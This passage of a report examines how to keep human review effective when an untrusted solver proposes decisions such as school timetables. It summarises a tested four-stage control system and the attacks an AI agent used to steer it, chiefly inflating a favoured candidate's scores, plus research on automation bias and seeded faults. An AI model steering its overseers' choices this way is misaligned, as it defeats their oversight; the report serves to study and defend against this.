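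This right helps only against omissions that somebody notices. Publishing the option set before the decision, and letting principals and families make requests, gives more people a chance to notice them. Each request takes time, so the district may need to set a deadline. But it should not let the solver decide which requests are reasonable.

### A system that combines several remedies

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Santander, built and tested a system that combines several of these measures. It works in four stages:

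1. A generator with no goals of its own produces more candidates than the final set needs and fixes the list.
2. An AI agent scores the candidates and gives reasons, but cannot add or remove any.
3. A fixed program discards candidates that break hard constraints or score too low, keeps those on the Pareto frontier, limits how many come from each category, and draws the final set by a weighted lottery.
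4. A last program requires an argument for and against each option, checks for mandatory disclosures and randomises the order.

Repeated problems stop the output until a person has reviewed it.

The researchers simulated fifteen tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. They tried five attacks on the system, with all its protections in place and with some of them removed or altered. An attack counted as successful if it biased what the system presented without causing a block. With every protection in place, 45.3% of the attacks succeeded. Without the limits on categories, the rate rose to 57.3%, the largest increase from removing any one protection.

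| Attack | Success rate across all configurations |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating the scores of a favoured candidate | 83.3% |
| Giving every candidate a score just above the minimum | 74.8% |
| Probing the lottery for patterns | 34.4% |
| Giving one-sided reasons | 30.0% |
| Trying to influence the order | 0% |

The two most successful attacks used the scores, which still came from the agent, so it could influence which candidates survived even after losing the power to remove them. A school district can avoid part of this problem by having a fixed program calculate the peak and the average change for each timetable. No program can do this for considerations that have no usable measure, so the solver should not score those.

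The results give only weak evidence for some of the other protections. Revealing the lottery's random number to the agent left the overall success rate at 45.3%, and a version that combined several kinds of stress had a slightly lower rate, 42.6%. Small differences like these may be noise, since there were few runs for each combination and no confidence intervals. Two stricter versions stopped every attack, but only because they blocked all output.

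The experiments also did not include a system without protections, so they cannot show how much the protections together reduce steering. The pool of candidates was small and fixed, and the researchers ruled out collusion between agents. They did not test the omission of options, because the agent could not omit any. The generator determined which options appeared, and whoever writes its rules can leave options out before the agent sees them. No people took part, so it is unknown whether a reviewer shown balanced reasons in a random order would choose differently.

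## What a formal pass does to the reviewer's attention

Limits on the solver do little good if the reviewer does not examine the options properly. A reviewer who knows that a timetable has passed the check may spend the time saved on staffing, siblings and fairness, or may assume there is little left to find.

### Saving effort and losing attention

In a hypothetical example, an official used to spend 30 minutes reviewing each timetable, including 18 minutes checking that it followed the rules. The table shows three ways the official might respond when a program takes over the rule checking.

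| | Minutes on the rules | Minutes on the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Saves the effort | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Moves the effort to the remainder | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Neglects the remainder | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Reviewers are sensible to drop the 18 minutes because the program does that work better, so a shorter review is not evidence of neglect. To show neglect, a study has to find that people miss more of the faults the check did not cover.

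A reviewer could reasonably check the remainder less closely if a pass made residual faults less likely. With human planners it might, since a planner who breaks rules may be careless about other things too. Suppose careful planners make half of all timetables, breaking a rule in 2% of them and leaving a residual fault in 2%. Careless planners make the other half, and their rates are 20% for broken rules and 10% for residual faults. If the two kinds of mistake are otherwise unrelated, 6% of all timetables have a residual fault, compared with 5.6% of those that pass, so even here a pass is weak evidence about the remainder.

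If a solver retries until it passes, the pass may be no evidence at all. Careful and careless solvers both end up with one, so the figure in this example stays at 6%.

### Editing a letter with the spelling checker on

The closest experiment to this situation tested a spelling and grammar checker. Dennis Galletta, an information-systems researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues (2005) asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. Word underlined suspected errors for 37 of them as they worked, while the other 28 had this feature turned off.

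The letter contained five instances of each of three kinds of problem:

- real errors that the software flagged
- correct passages that it flagged by mistake
- real errors that it did not flag, such as "role-out" for "roll-out"

The researchers split the students at their median score on university admission tests into 33 stronger and 32 weaker readers, then counted the problems left in each edited letter.

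| Kind of problem | Stronger readers with the software on | Weaker readers with the software on |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, flagged | Left fewer | Left far fewer, and matched the stronger readers |
| Correct passages, flagged | Spoiled more | Spoiled more |
| Real errors, not flagged | Left nearly twice as many | Left more |

The stronger readers were much better than the weaker ones at finding the unflagged errors when the software was off, but they lost that advantage completely when it was on. The researchers concluded that skilled readers relied on the software too much and stopped looking for errors it had missed.

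CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* describes an earlier stage of the work with 33 undergraduates. The stronger readers averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while the weaker readers averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals combine the three kinds of problem, so part of the increase probably came from students who changed correct text on the software's advice.

The unflagged errors resemble residual faults. "Role" is a correctly spelled word, so a program that looks up spellings will accept it, and only a reader who thinks about the meaning will notice the mistake. But nobody had told the students exactly what the software covered, so they may reasonably have expected it to catch such errors, while a reviewer with a clear scope statement has less reason to expect this of a formal check.

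The underlining may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the letter. That would not happen with a passing timetable, which has no flags. The experiment was small as well, with an average of about 16 students in each of the four groups. It gives good reason to expect some loss of attention, even in skilled people, but it does not reliably predict a doubling for school officials.

### Mammograms without a prompt

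Studies of breast screening involve professionals and higher stakes. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the software misses a cancer.

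They gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the software's output. They deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed, marking either nothing or only the wrong places. The readers recalled so few of these patients that the researchers ran a second study, in which 19 other readers saw the same cases without computer output. Ratings by senior readers suggested that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. The table shows the share of the other 24 that readers recalled.

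| Cancers | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 61% | 73% |
| Software marked nothing | 33% | 54% |
| Software marked only the wrong places | 55% | 67% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers designed the second study in response to the first, so they could not randomly assign readers to the two. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the gap.

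Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing prompt could have this effect. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly. They may also have seen something doubtful and taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance that it was harmless. In the second case they were paying attention but relied too much on the software. An official could make the same mistake by noticing an early preschool opening and reasoning that a timetable with a serious problem would not have passed the formal check.

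The readers had reason to rely on the software. It placed prompts on 73% of the healthy patients' films, so a film without prompts was evidence of health. When healthy patients' films had no prompts, readers with the software made more correct decisions than readers without it. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on missing prompts can be rational. The readers had also used the software in an earlier trial where it missed about a third of the cancers, compared with two-thirds in this one, and nobody had told them about the change.

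An unmarked film was some evidence that a patient had no cancer, because the software checked for cancer, even though it sometimes missed it. A program that checks start times doesn't check preschool staffing, so its formal pass provides no such evidence about staffing. An official who is reassured about staffing by that pass is making a worse inference than the mammogram readers did.

### An explicit all-clear

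When a prompt is missing, the reviewer sees no message, whereas a reviewer in the design studied here sees a stated pass on every option. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) comes closer to this design. Students searched mammograms for simulated cancers with the help of computer messages. In two experiments, a message appeared beside an image only when the software suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software suspected no cancer.

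Each of the 152 participants saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software missed 10 of the 30. Participants knew the messages were sometimes wrong, but not how often.

They missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message. The gap in miss rates between cancers the software flagged and cancers it didn't was also wider. They missed the fewest when the software showed "Cancer Present" for a suspected cancer and nothing otherwise. False alarms did not differ significantly between the versions.

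Here too, the all-clear was partly informative. Of the 190 images that the software did not flag, 10 (about 5%) contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all images. Participants had reason to be somewhat less suspicious of the unflagged images, but they may have lowered their suspicion more than the evidence justified.

This is the best evidence that an explicit all-clear can be worse than silence. The participants were students with a short training session, not radiologists, and the comparison is between separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups. No experiment included a version without computer messages, so the results cannot show whether the software helped or harmed detection overall.

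### Code review after automated testing

Software development has a division of labour closer to the one in this design. Many projects use *continuous integration*, in which a program builds and tests each proposed change before developers review it. The tests check for some kinds of fault, and the reviewers judge, for example, whether the change is a good idea and whether others will understand the code.

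In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had adopted the testing service Travis CI. After the projects adopted it, reviewers discussed proposed changes less. Developers did not revise their proposals correspondingly less, so the researchers concluded that they were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

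Either response in the first table could explain this. Reviewers may have stopped writing comments such as "this breaks the login page" because the tests now reported those problems, which would be a sensible way to save effort. Or they may also have stopped asking about the design. Cassee and colleagues measured discussion rather than missed defects, so their results do not show which happened.

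*Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, based on about 578,000 automated builds, found that a successful build was more likely to attract new reviewers to a proposed change. The two results are compatible, since one compares projects before and after they adopted testing and the other compares passes with failures. Developers may wait for a pass before reviewing a change. A pass would then prompt review, as it is meant to do for a timetable.

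### Tests with AI-written code and formal proofs

More recent studies each address only part of the question. A search found no experiments that attach a formal-proof label to a decision and then count the faults people miss.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested such a label in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, but they measured trust rather than missed faults. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. One group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that their automated adviser would respect their investment preferences. Other groups had an automated adviser certified by an agency, an automated adviser with no assurance, or a human adviser.

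The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust, though it did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, but the researchers treat this difference as only descriptive, and the reported medians exceed the sum participants supposedly had available to invest. If laypeople barely respond to the word "verified", a pass might harm their attention less than the mammogram studies suggest. However, the participants read about the proof once, in an imaginary situation, while an official who has seen a check give correct results for months has had time to learn to rely on it.

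People who work with a verifier may respond differently. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT while writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Seven said they trusted ChatGPT's answers, and two of those said this was because they could test the answers with Dafny. That is a good reason to trust an answer on whatever Dafny proves, but not on anything the students left out of the specification.

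Reviewers seem to be more careful when they know an AI system wrote something, at least by their own account. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 50.9% of respondents who compared AI-written and human-written changes said they scrutinized non-trivial logic more strictly in the AI-written ones. Respondents also described relying less on explanations and more on concrete validation. This preference could lead reviewers to give less weight to the questions left to human judgment, because a worry about fairness is less concrete than a passing test.

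*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people reviewed code labelled as AI-generated with the same scrutiny but took longer. The researchers deliberately supplied no tests with the code, so the study shows how people respond to an AI label by itself. In this report's design, the reviewer knows both that an untrusted solver produced the timetable and that it passed the formal checks. These two facts may affect the reviewer's attention in opposite ways, and no result here shows which has the stronger effect.

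### Why attention may drop

#### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own search or judgment. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as when Galletta's students introduced errors into correct sentences. It can also produce *errors of omission*, where people miss something because the computer did not point it out. Errors of omission matter more after a pass, since the reviewer has no flagged problem to respond to.

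The effort of checking probably contributes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people rely on an AI system more when its output takes more effort to check. The parts left to human judgment usually take the most effort. For example, telephoning a preschool about its staffing takes longer than reading a column of start times.

The same summary describes a study of 22 professional analysts who reviewed analyses produced by AI. They first checked what procedure the system had followed, and didn't ask whether the results made sense until something looked wrong. A formal check removes the most obvious signs that something is wrong, such as a school with two start times. An analyst with this habit might therefore approve a timetable that passes the check without asking whether it makes sense.

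#### Rarity

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target object. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The low-prevalence effect is a practical concern in cancer screening, where there are only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

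People may miss rare targets for several reasons. One theory is that some misses are slips by people used to answering "nothing there", which is why Patterson and Kunar had participants confirm every answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. Approving one acceptable timetable after another could have a similar effect, although reviewing a timetable involves more thought than scanning an image.

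A check makes faults rarer in the cases a reviewer sees, but it may not make *residual* faults rarer. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 timetables break a rule and another 40 have a residual fault. The check removes the 80, so the share with any fault falls from 12% to 4.3%. But the share with a residual fault rises slightly, from 4% to 4.3%, because the same 40 are now among 920 timetables instead of 1,000.

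The effect on the reviewer therefore depends on whether attention follows the overall rate of faults or the rate of each kind. A baggage-screening game gives some evidence that it follows the rate of each kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, said players seemed highly sensitive to the frequency of individual items.

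If reviewers behave like these players, removing rule breaches should not by itself make them miss more of the remaining faults, but they would still miss the unusual ones. A reviewer who has seen ten timetables with staffing problems will probably look for another, but may overlook the first one that leaves a disabled pupil without transport. If reviewers instead form a general impression of how often anything is wrong, the check will make them less watchful.

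#### Shared responsibility

A reviewer may also search less for problems because a formal check has already run. The people who wrote the constraints may have left out a difficult matter because they expected the reviewer to consider it, while the reviewer assumes they included everything important. In that case nobody considers it, even though neither side is being lazy.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin, and one experiment gives a reason for doubt. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* addresses the worry that readers will search carelessly if they expect computer prompts to catch what they miss. Participants who searched each mammogram before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the prompts from the start, and had no more false alarms. But they missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly,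 11% compared with 6%.

People who expected a second look did no worse than people who had the computer's help from the beginning. However, the comparison did not include people who expected no help. The order also differs from this design, where the check comes first and the reviewer looks last.

#### A pass read as general approval

A reviewer can also easily take "passed" or a green mark to mean that the whole timetable is sound, not just that it meets the checked conditions, especially when those conditions are technical.

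*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and translates the results back into ordinary language. The system marks a claim green when Lean has verified it, but it also marks every assumption green, because students are free to assume what they like. A student who reads green as "correct" could therefore miss an assumption that the exercise does not allow. Guo and colleagues argue that users can trust the feedback only after confirming that the system has interpreted their proof as they intended, so the interface shows its interpretation of each step.

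*Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university course materials that an AI system had produced and a tutor had checked. Students seemed to rely on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials themselves. This worked because they knew and trusted the tutor, but the paper warns that the label could keep reassuring students after the tutor's checks had become superficial.

A program's constraints can become out of date, even though the program doesn't get tired as a tutor does. If a district opens a school for pupils who need special transport and nobody adds a condition for it, timetables will still pass as before. A pass will then be weaker evidence that a timetable is acceptable, but officials will have had another year to get used to trusting it.

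### Fewer faults can still mean more harm

A formal check may be worth having even if it makes reviewers less attentive. In a hypothetical example, reviewers handle 1,000 decisions, of which 80 break a rule and another 40 have faults the check can't detect. Without the check, reviewers miss 30% of each kind, or 36 faulty decisions in total. With it, the 80 rule-breaking decisions never reach them, and they miss 60% of the other faults, or 24 decisions.

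| Faults that slip through | No check | Check, with less attention | Check, with the same attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule breaches | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual faults | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The check reduces the total by a third even with less attentive reviewers. But it also replaces 24 rule breaches with 12 extra residual faults. If a rule breach does one unit of harm and a residual fault does c units, the harm is

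24 + 12c without the check, and 24c with it.

Adding the formal check increases total harm when a residual fault is more than twice as harmful as a rule breach (c > 2). For example, if a residual fault is three times as harmful, total harm rises from 60 to 72, although fewer faulty decisions get through.

Residual faults could well be worse than breaches of the formal rules. A breach may mean that a school opens five minutes too early, while a residual fault may leave small children waiting outside a preschool with no staff. In other cases the rule prevents the greater harm, such as a limit on the radiation dose to the spinal cord.

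The more harmful the residual faults are, the smaller the loss of attention that would cancel the check's benefit. The next table shows how far reviewers' miss rate for these faults could rise from 30% before the check did more harm than good.

| Harm of a residual fault, compared with a rule breach | Highest share that reviewers can miss |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| Twice as much | 60% |
| Three times | 50% |
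| Five times | 42% |
| Ten times | 36% |

The doubling in the example is about as large as the change among Galletta's stronger readers. The change among the mammogram readers was smaller. They missed 67% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 46% without it, an increase of a little under half. The same proportional increase would raise the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to about 44%. The check would then do more harm than good only if a residual fault were more than 4.4 times as harmful as a rule breach.

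The result also depends on the example's assumption that reviewers without a check would catch 70% of rule breaches. They might with ten schools, but with a hundred schools and thousands of pairs to compare, they would probably catch a much smaller share. If they missed 60% of the breaches, 48 would go undetected without the check, and a residual fault would have to be more than four times as harmful to outweigh the check's benefit.

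The example also leaves out the replacements for the 80 rejected decisions. In practice, the solver would replace them with decisions that pass the check, and some of these would have residual faults. At the rate found among the other 920, three or four of the replacements would be faulty. About 26 residual faults would then slip through instead of 24, and the check would do more harm than good if a residual fault were more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a breach.

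Removing the check would rarely be the best response, since the last column of the first table shows a much better result. If reviewers kept their attention on the remainder, only 12 faults would slip through, none of them rule breaches. If they also used the time the check saves and missed only 20% of residual faults, the number would fall to 8. A district cannot tell from published experiments which of these outcomes it will get, so it has to measure how many residual faults its own reviewers miss, for instance by placing known faults in the queue.

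## Keeping the human review effective and measuring it

If reviewers miss residual faults, a district can change what they see first, ask them narrower questions, give them fewer cases or add a second reviewer. Trials support some of these measures, but none of the trials below used work that had already passed a formal check. Most tested people getting advice from an AI system, so the results apply to this design only by analogy.

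### Making people think before they see the answer

The most direct evidence concerns *cognitive forcing*, interrupting a quick judgment so that a person thinks a decision through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

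Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others faced one of three obstacles:

- They made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked to ask for it.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI system | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with an obstacle |
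|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles reduced the harm from wrong advice and kept the overall benefit of advice. But when the AI system was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI system. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording a judgment first works better than a simple delay.

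Participants found the versions with obstacles more complex. Those who liked and trusted their version more also tended to do worse when the AI system was wrong, so a designer who relies on user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong version. The benefit was larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the system was wrong, the share of them who got the whole replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

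Recording a judgment first also leaves evidence, which a delay does not. The reviewer of a school timetable can write down what she wants from it, rank the options without seeing which one the solver prefers, and then explain any change she makes after seeing the solver's preference. This might take an extra hour, which is reasonable for a decision made once in many years. A manager who approves rosters every week, though, might soon start writing the same vague first judgment each time.

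Thinking longer does not supply missing knowledge. An official who doesn't know that a preschool cannot staff an early opening, for example, will not learn it by waiting 30 seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do.

### When explanations help

A designer might instead ask the solver to explain its preference. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system, including when it was wrong. People seemed to take an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, without judging the explanation's content. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues cannot isolate this effect because every suggestion came with an explanation.

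Buçinca and colleagues note, however, that explanations have generally improved people's overall performance compared with predictions alone, even though they often fail to expose the AI's mistakes.

Sánchez suggests that AI support helps when people can check its output easily. In trials of cancer screening and colonoscopy, doctors could look at the place the software had marked, and they found more cancers and growths. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, where checking a proposed diagnosis took much the same reasoning as making one. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the trials did not test it.

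A correct explanation should give the reviewer something to verify. If a solver writes, to take an invented example, "The head of Ortega preschool confirmed on 12 February that two staff can start at 7:30", the reviewer can call the head. "This timetable balances the needs of all families" gives the reviewer nothing to check. An untrusted solver could invent the confirmation, so the reviewer or a colleague has to make the call.

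### Narrower questions and smaller caseloads

Showing reviewers a statement of the check's limits instead of a green tick is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. Patterson and Kunar's experiments suggest that showing an explicit all-clear can be worse than showing nothing, but they do not show that a statement of limits works better than either. Reviewers may also stop reading a statement that hardly changes between cases, so it should open with whatever is unresolved in the current one.

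Specific questions can direct reviewers' attention to the parts left to human judgment. The form can ask which preschools would open at 7:50 and who confirmed their staffing, instead of "Do you approve this timetable?" Doctors already use checklists as a forcing measure, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that measures applied at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. But a fixed list can draw attention away from anything it leaves out, so the form should also include an open question, such as "Which family would this timetable hurt most?"

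A completed form does not prove that a reviewer checked the decision. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute notes that an organisation can tick off "the reviewer received instructions" without knowing whether the reviewer follows them. He would test directly whether they do, though he acknowledges that such testing is slow and costly. Training alone may not be enough. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. Because all of them had been trained, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm from those errors.

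The reason to limit caseloads is the general finding that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruptions and heavy workloads, but this finding does not establish a specific limit. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, a reviewer with six free hours can handle at most 12 cases a day. A reviewer who receives 40 has only nine minutes for each. An organisation can lower the limit further if its reviewers miss more faults late in the day. Lower limits require more reviewers or slow down decisions.

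### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of residual faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of the faults. But suppose instead that both miss a fifth of the faults because neither knows anything about preschool staffing, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but now both miss 21% of the faults. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a principal working alongside a transport coordinator, is therefore more useful than a second transport coordinator.

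The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

One person with good software can sometimes do at least as well as two people. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. But that software looked for the same cancers as the readers, whereas a formal check does not cover the requirements left to human judgment, so it cannot replace a second reviewer.

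### Planting faults in the queue

A *seeded fault* is a known defect added to the review queue to test whether reviewers notice it. In airport security, for example, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray scan of a real bag and then shows the screener whether they caught it.

In a constructed example, a preschool's head has written to the district that nobody can open the building before 8:15. A staff member takes a timetable that passes the formal check, moves that preschool to 7:50 and reruns the check to confirm that the altered timetable still passes. A reviewer who reads the letter can find the fault. The staff member should keep a list of planted faults that the solver cannot read, and a program should block the altered timetable from publication whatever the reviewer decides.

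Planting errors in an AI's suggestions can show reviewers' reliance on them that isn't visible in ordinary records. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The suggestions were wrong far more often than in real use, so these figures do not predict everyday performance.

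Reviewers have to name the fault as well as reject the option. Otherwise, someone who rejects half of the options at random would appear to catch half of the faults. The test also has to measure how often reviewers reject sound options. Planting faults in the review queue takes up review time and may make staff feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. Telling them in advance that some cases contain planted faults, but not which ones, should help.

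### How many seeded faults are enough

To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, the usual approximate formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

If reviewers catch about 80% of faults and the margin of error is 10 percentage points, then n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01 ≈ 61.5, so the test needs 62 seeded faults. Halving the margin requires about four times as many faults.

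| Expected detection rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

If one case in twenty contains a seeded fault, 62 faults require 1,240 cases. A hospital that makes a new roster for each of its 60 wards every week would reach that number in about five months. Seeding a larger share of cases would be quicker, but people look harder when faults are common, so the result would probably overstate how many faults they normally catch.

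The formula also treats every fault as an independent trial. If the 62 faults are divided among a few reviewers of differing skill, the true margin is wider than the formula gives. For example, with eight faults per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between any one reviewer's results, the test needs 105 faults instead of 62 for the same margin.

A district that sets its school hours once in many years can test its reviewers only in a rehearsal. If they catch eight of ten planted faults, their true catch rate could be from about 49% to 94%. A small test can still expose a very poor review, because reviewers who catch only two of ten probably miss at least about half of all faults.

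### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Organisations often have only the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects or changes what the solver proposed. If p is now the share of proposals with a residual fault, d the share of those faults that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects, the override rate is

r = p·d + (1 − p)·f.

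Three very different constructed situations give the same rate.

| | Proposals with a fault (p) | Faults caught (d) | Sound proposals rejected (f) | Override rate (r) | Proposals approved with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good solver, careful reviewer | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Poor solver, careless reviewer | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Faultless solver, arbitrary reviewer | 0% | – | 2% | 2% | 0% |

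A 2% override rate can come from a review that is excellent, nearly useless, or only harmful. A high rate is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be rejecting good proposals.

Seeded faults make the override rate more informative because they provide d, the share of faulty proposals that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers override 6% of all proposals, catch 80% of seeded faults and reject 2% of the proposals that a later audit finds sound. Then the share of proposals that are faulty is p = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5%. Reviewers miss a fifth of these, so about 1% of all proposals are approved with a fault. This estimate assumes that seeded faults are as hard to find as real ones.

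### Judging the changes, the time and the agreement

An organisation can assess the quality of reviewers' changes by showing the solver's version and the reviewer's version to judges who do not know which is which. If the judges prefer each version equally often, the changes add little on average. The changes may still matter if a few prevented serious harm, so the judges should also record how much better one version is than the other.

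Review time is mainly useful for detecting reviews that were too short. A reviewer who approved a timetable in 40 seconds did not have time to call a preschool. Longer reviews are not necessarily better, since the readers in the Swedish trial did less work and found more cancers.

Comparing reviewers who know the solver's preference with reviewers who don't shows how much it influences reviewers' choices. For example, two groups might choose from the same five timetables, with only one group told which timetable the solver prefers. If 70% of that group choose it, compared with 40% of the other, knowing the preference changed the choice of about 30% of the informed group. A third group could write down what it wants before seeing any timetable, which would show whether the options leave out something people want. These comparisons don't show that the solver is wrong, because it may have found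 a good timetable that the other reviewers overlooked.

### Radiotherapy plans in rehearsal and in real care

The stakes can also change how people review. Chris McIntosh and colleagues (2021) at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto had oncologists compare two radiotherapy plans for each of 100 men with prostate cancer. A radiation therapist had made one plan, and a machine-learning program had made the other using the plans of 99 earlier patients. The oncologists did not know which was which.

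Half of the men had already finished treatment, so the choice of plan had no consequences. The other half were about to start and would receive the chosen plan. According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network's own account, oncologists chose the machine's plan 83% of the time in the simulation but 61% of the time in real care. Hospital Healthcare reports that the difference was statistically significant and that the researchers could not fully explain it.

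The oncologists did not know which plans came from the machine, so simple distrust of machines cannot explain the drop. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when two plans were of similar quality, physicians chose the kind they had used before. That would do little harm. But *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the machine's plans as quantitatively superior. If so, some patients may have received a worse plan because it looked familiar. Real stakes changed the oncologists' choices, but these accounts do not establish whether the choices improved.

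The study took place at one hospital, and its two groups contained different patients, though they were similar in age and disease. The study is still a good reason not to rely on rehearsals alone. An override rate from a pilot may change once the decisions count, and reviewers who recognise a seeded case may treat it as an exercise. Where seeding is possible, the seeded cases should look like live ones.

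### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. After the centres introduced software that marks possible growths, their doctors still performed some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of those examinations, down from 28.4% before the software was introduced. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors.

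Critics have proposed other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

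The patients before and after also differed, but one of the differences weakens the critics' argument. The later group had more men, and men in the study were more likely to have an adenoma detected, so this change should have raised the detection rate.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

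| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. The two studies may be compatible, because the doctors in Poland were still using the software in other examinations, while those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the software. However, some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

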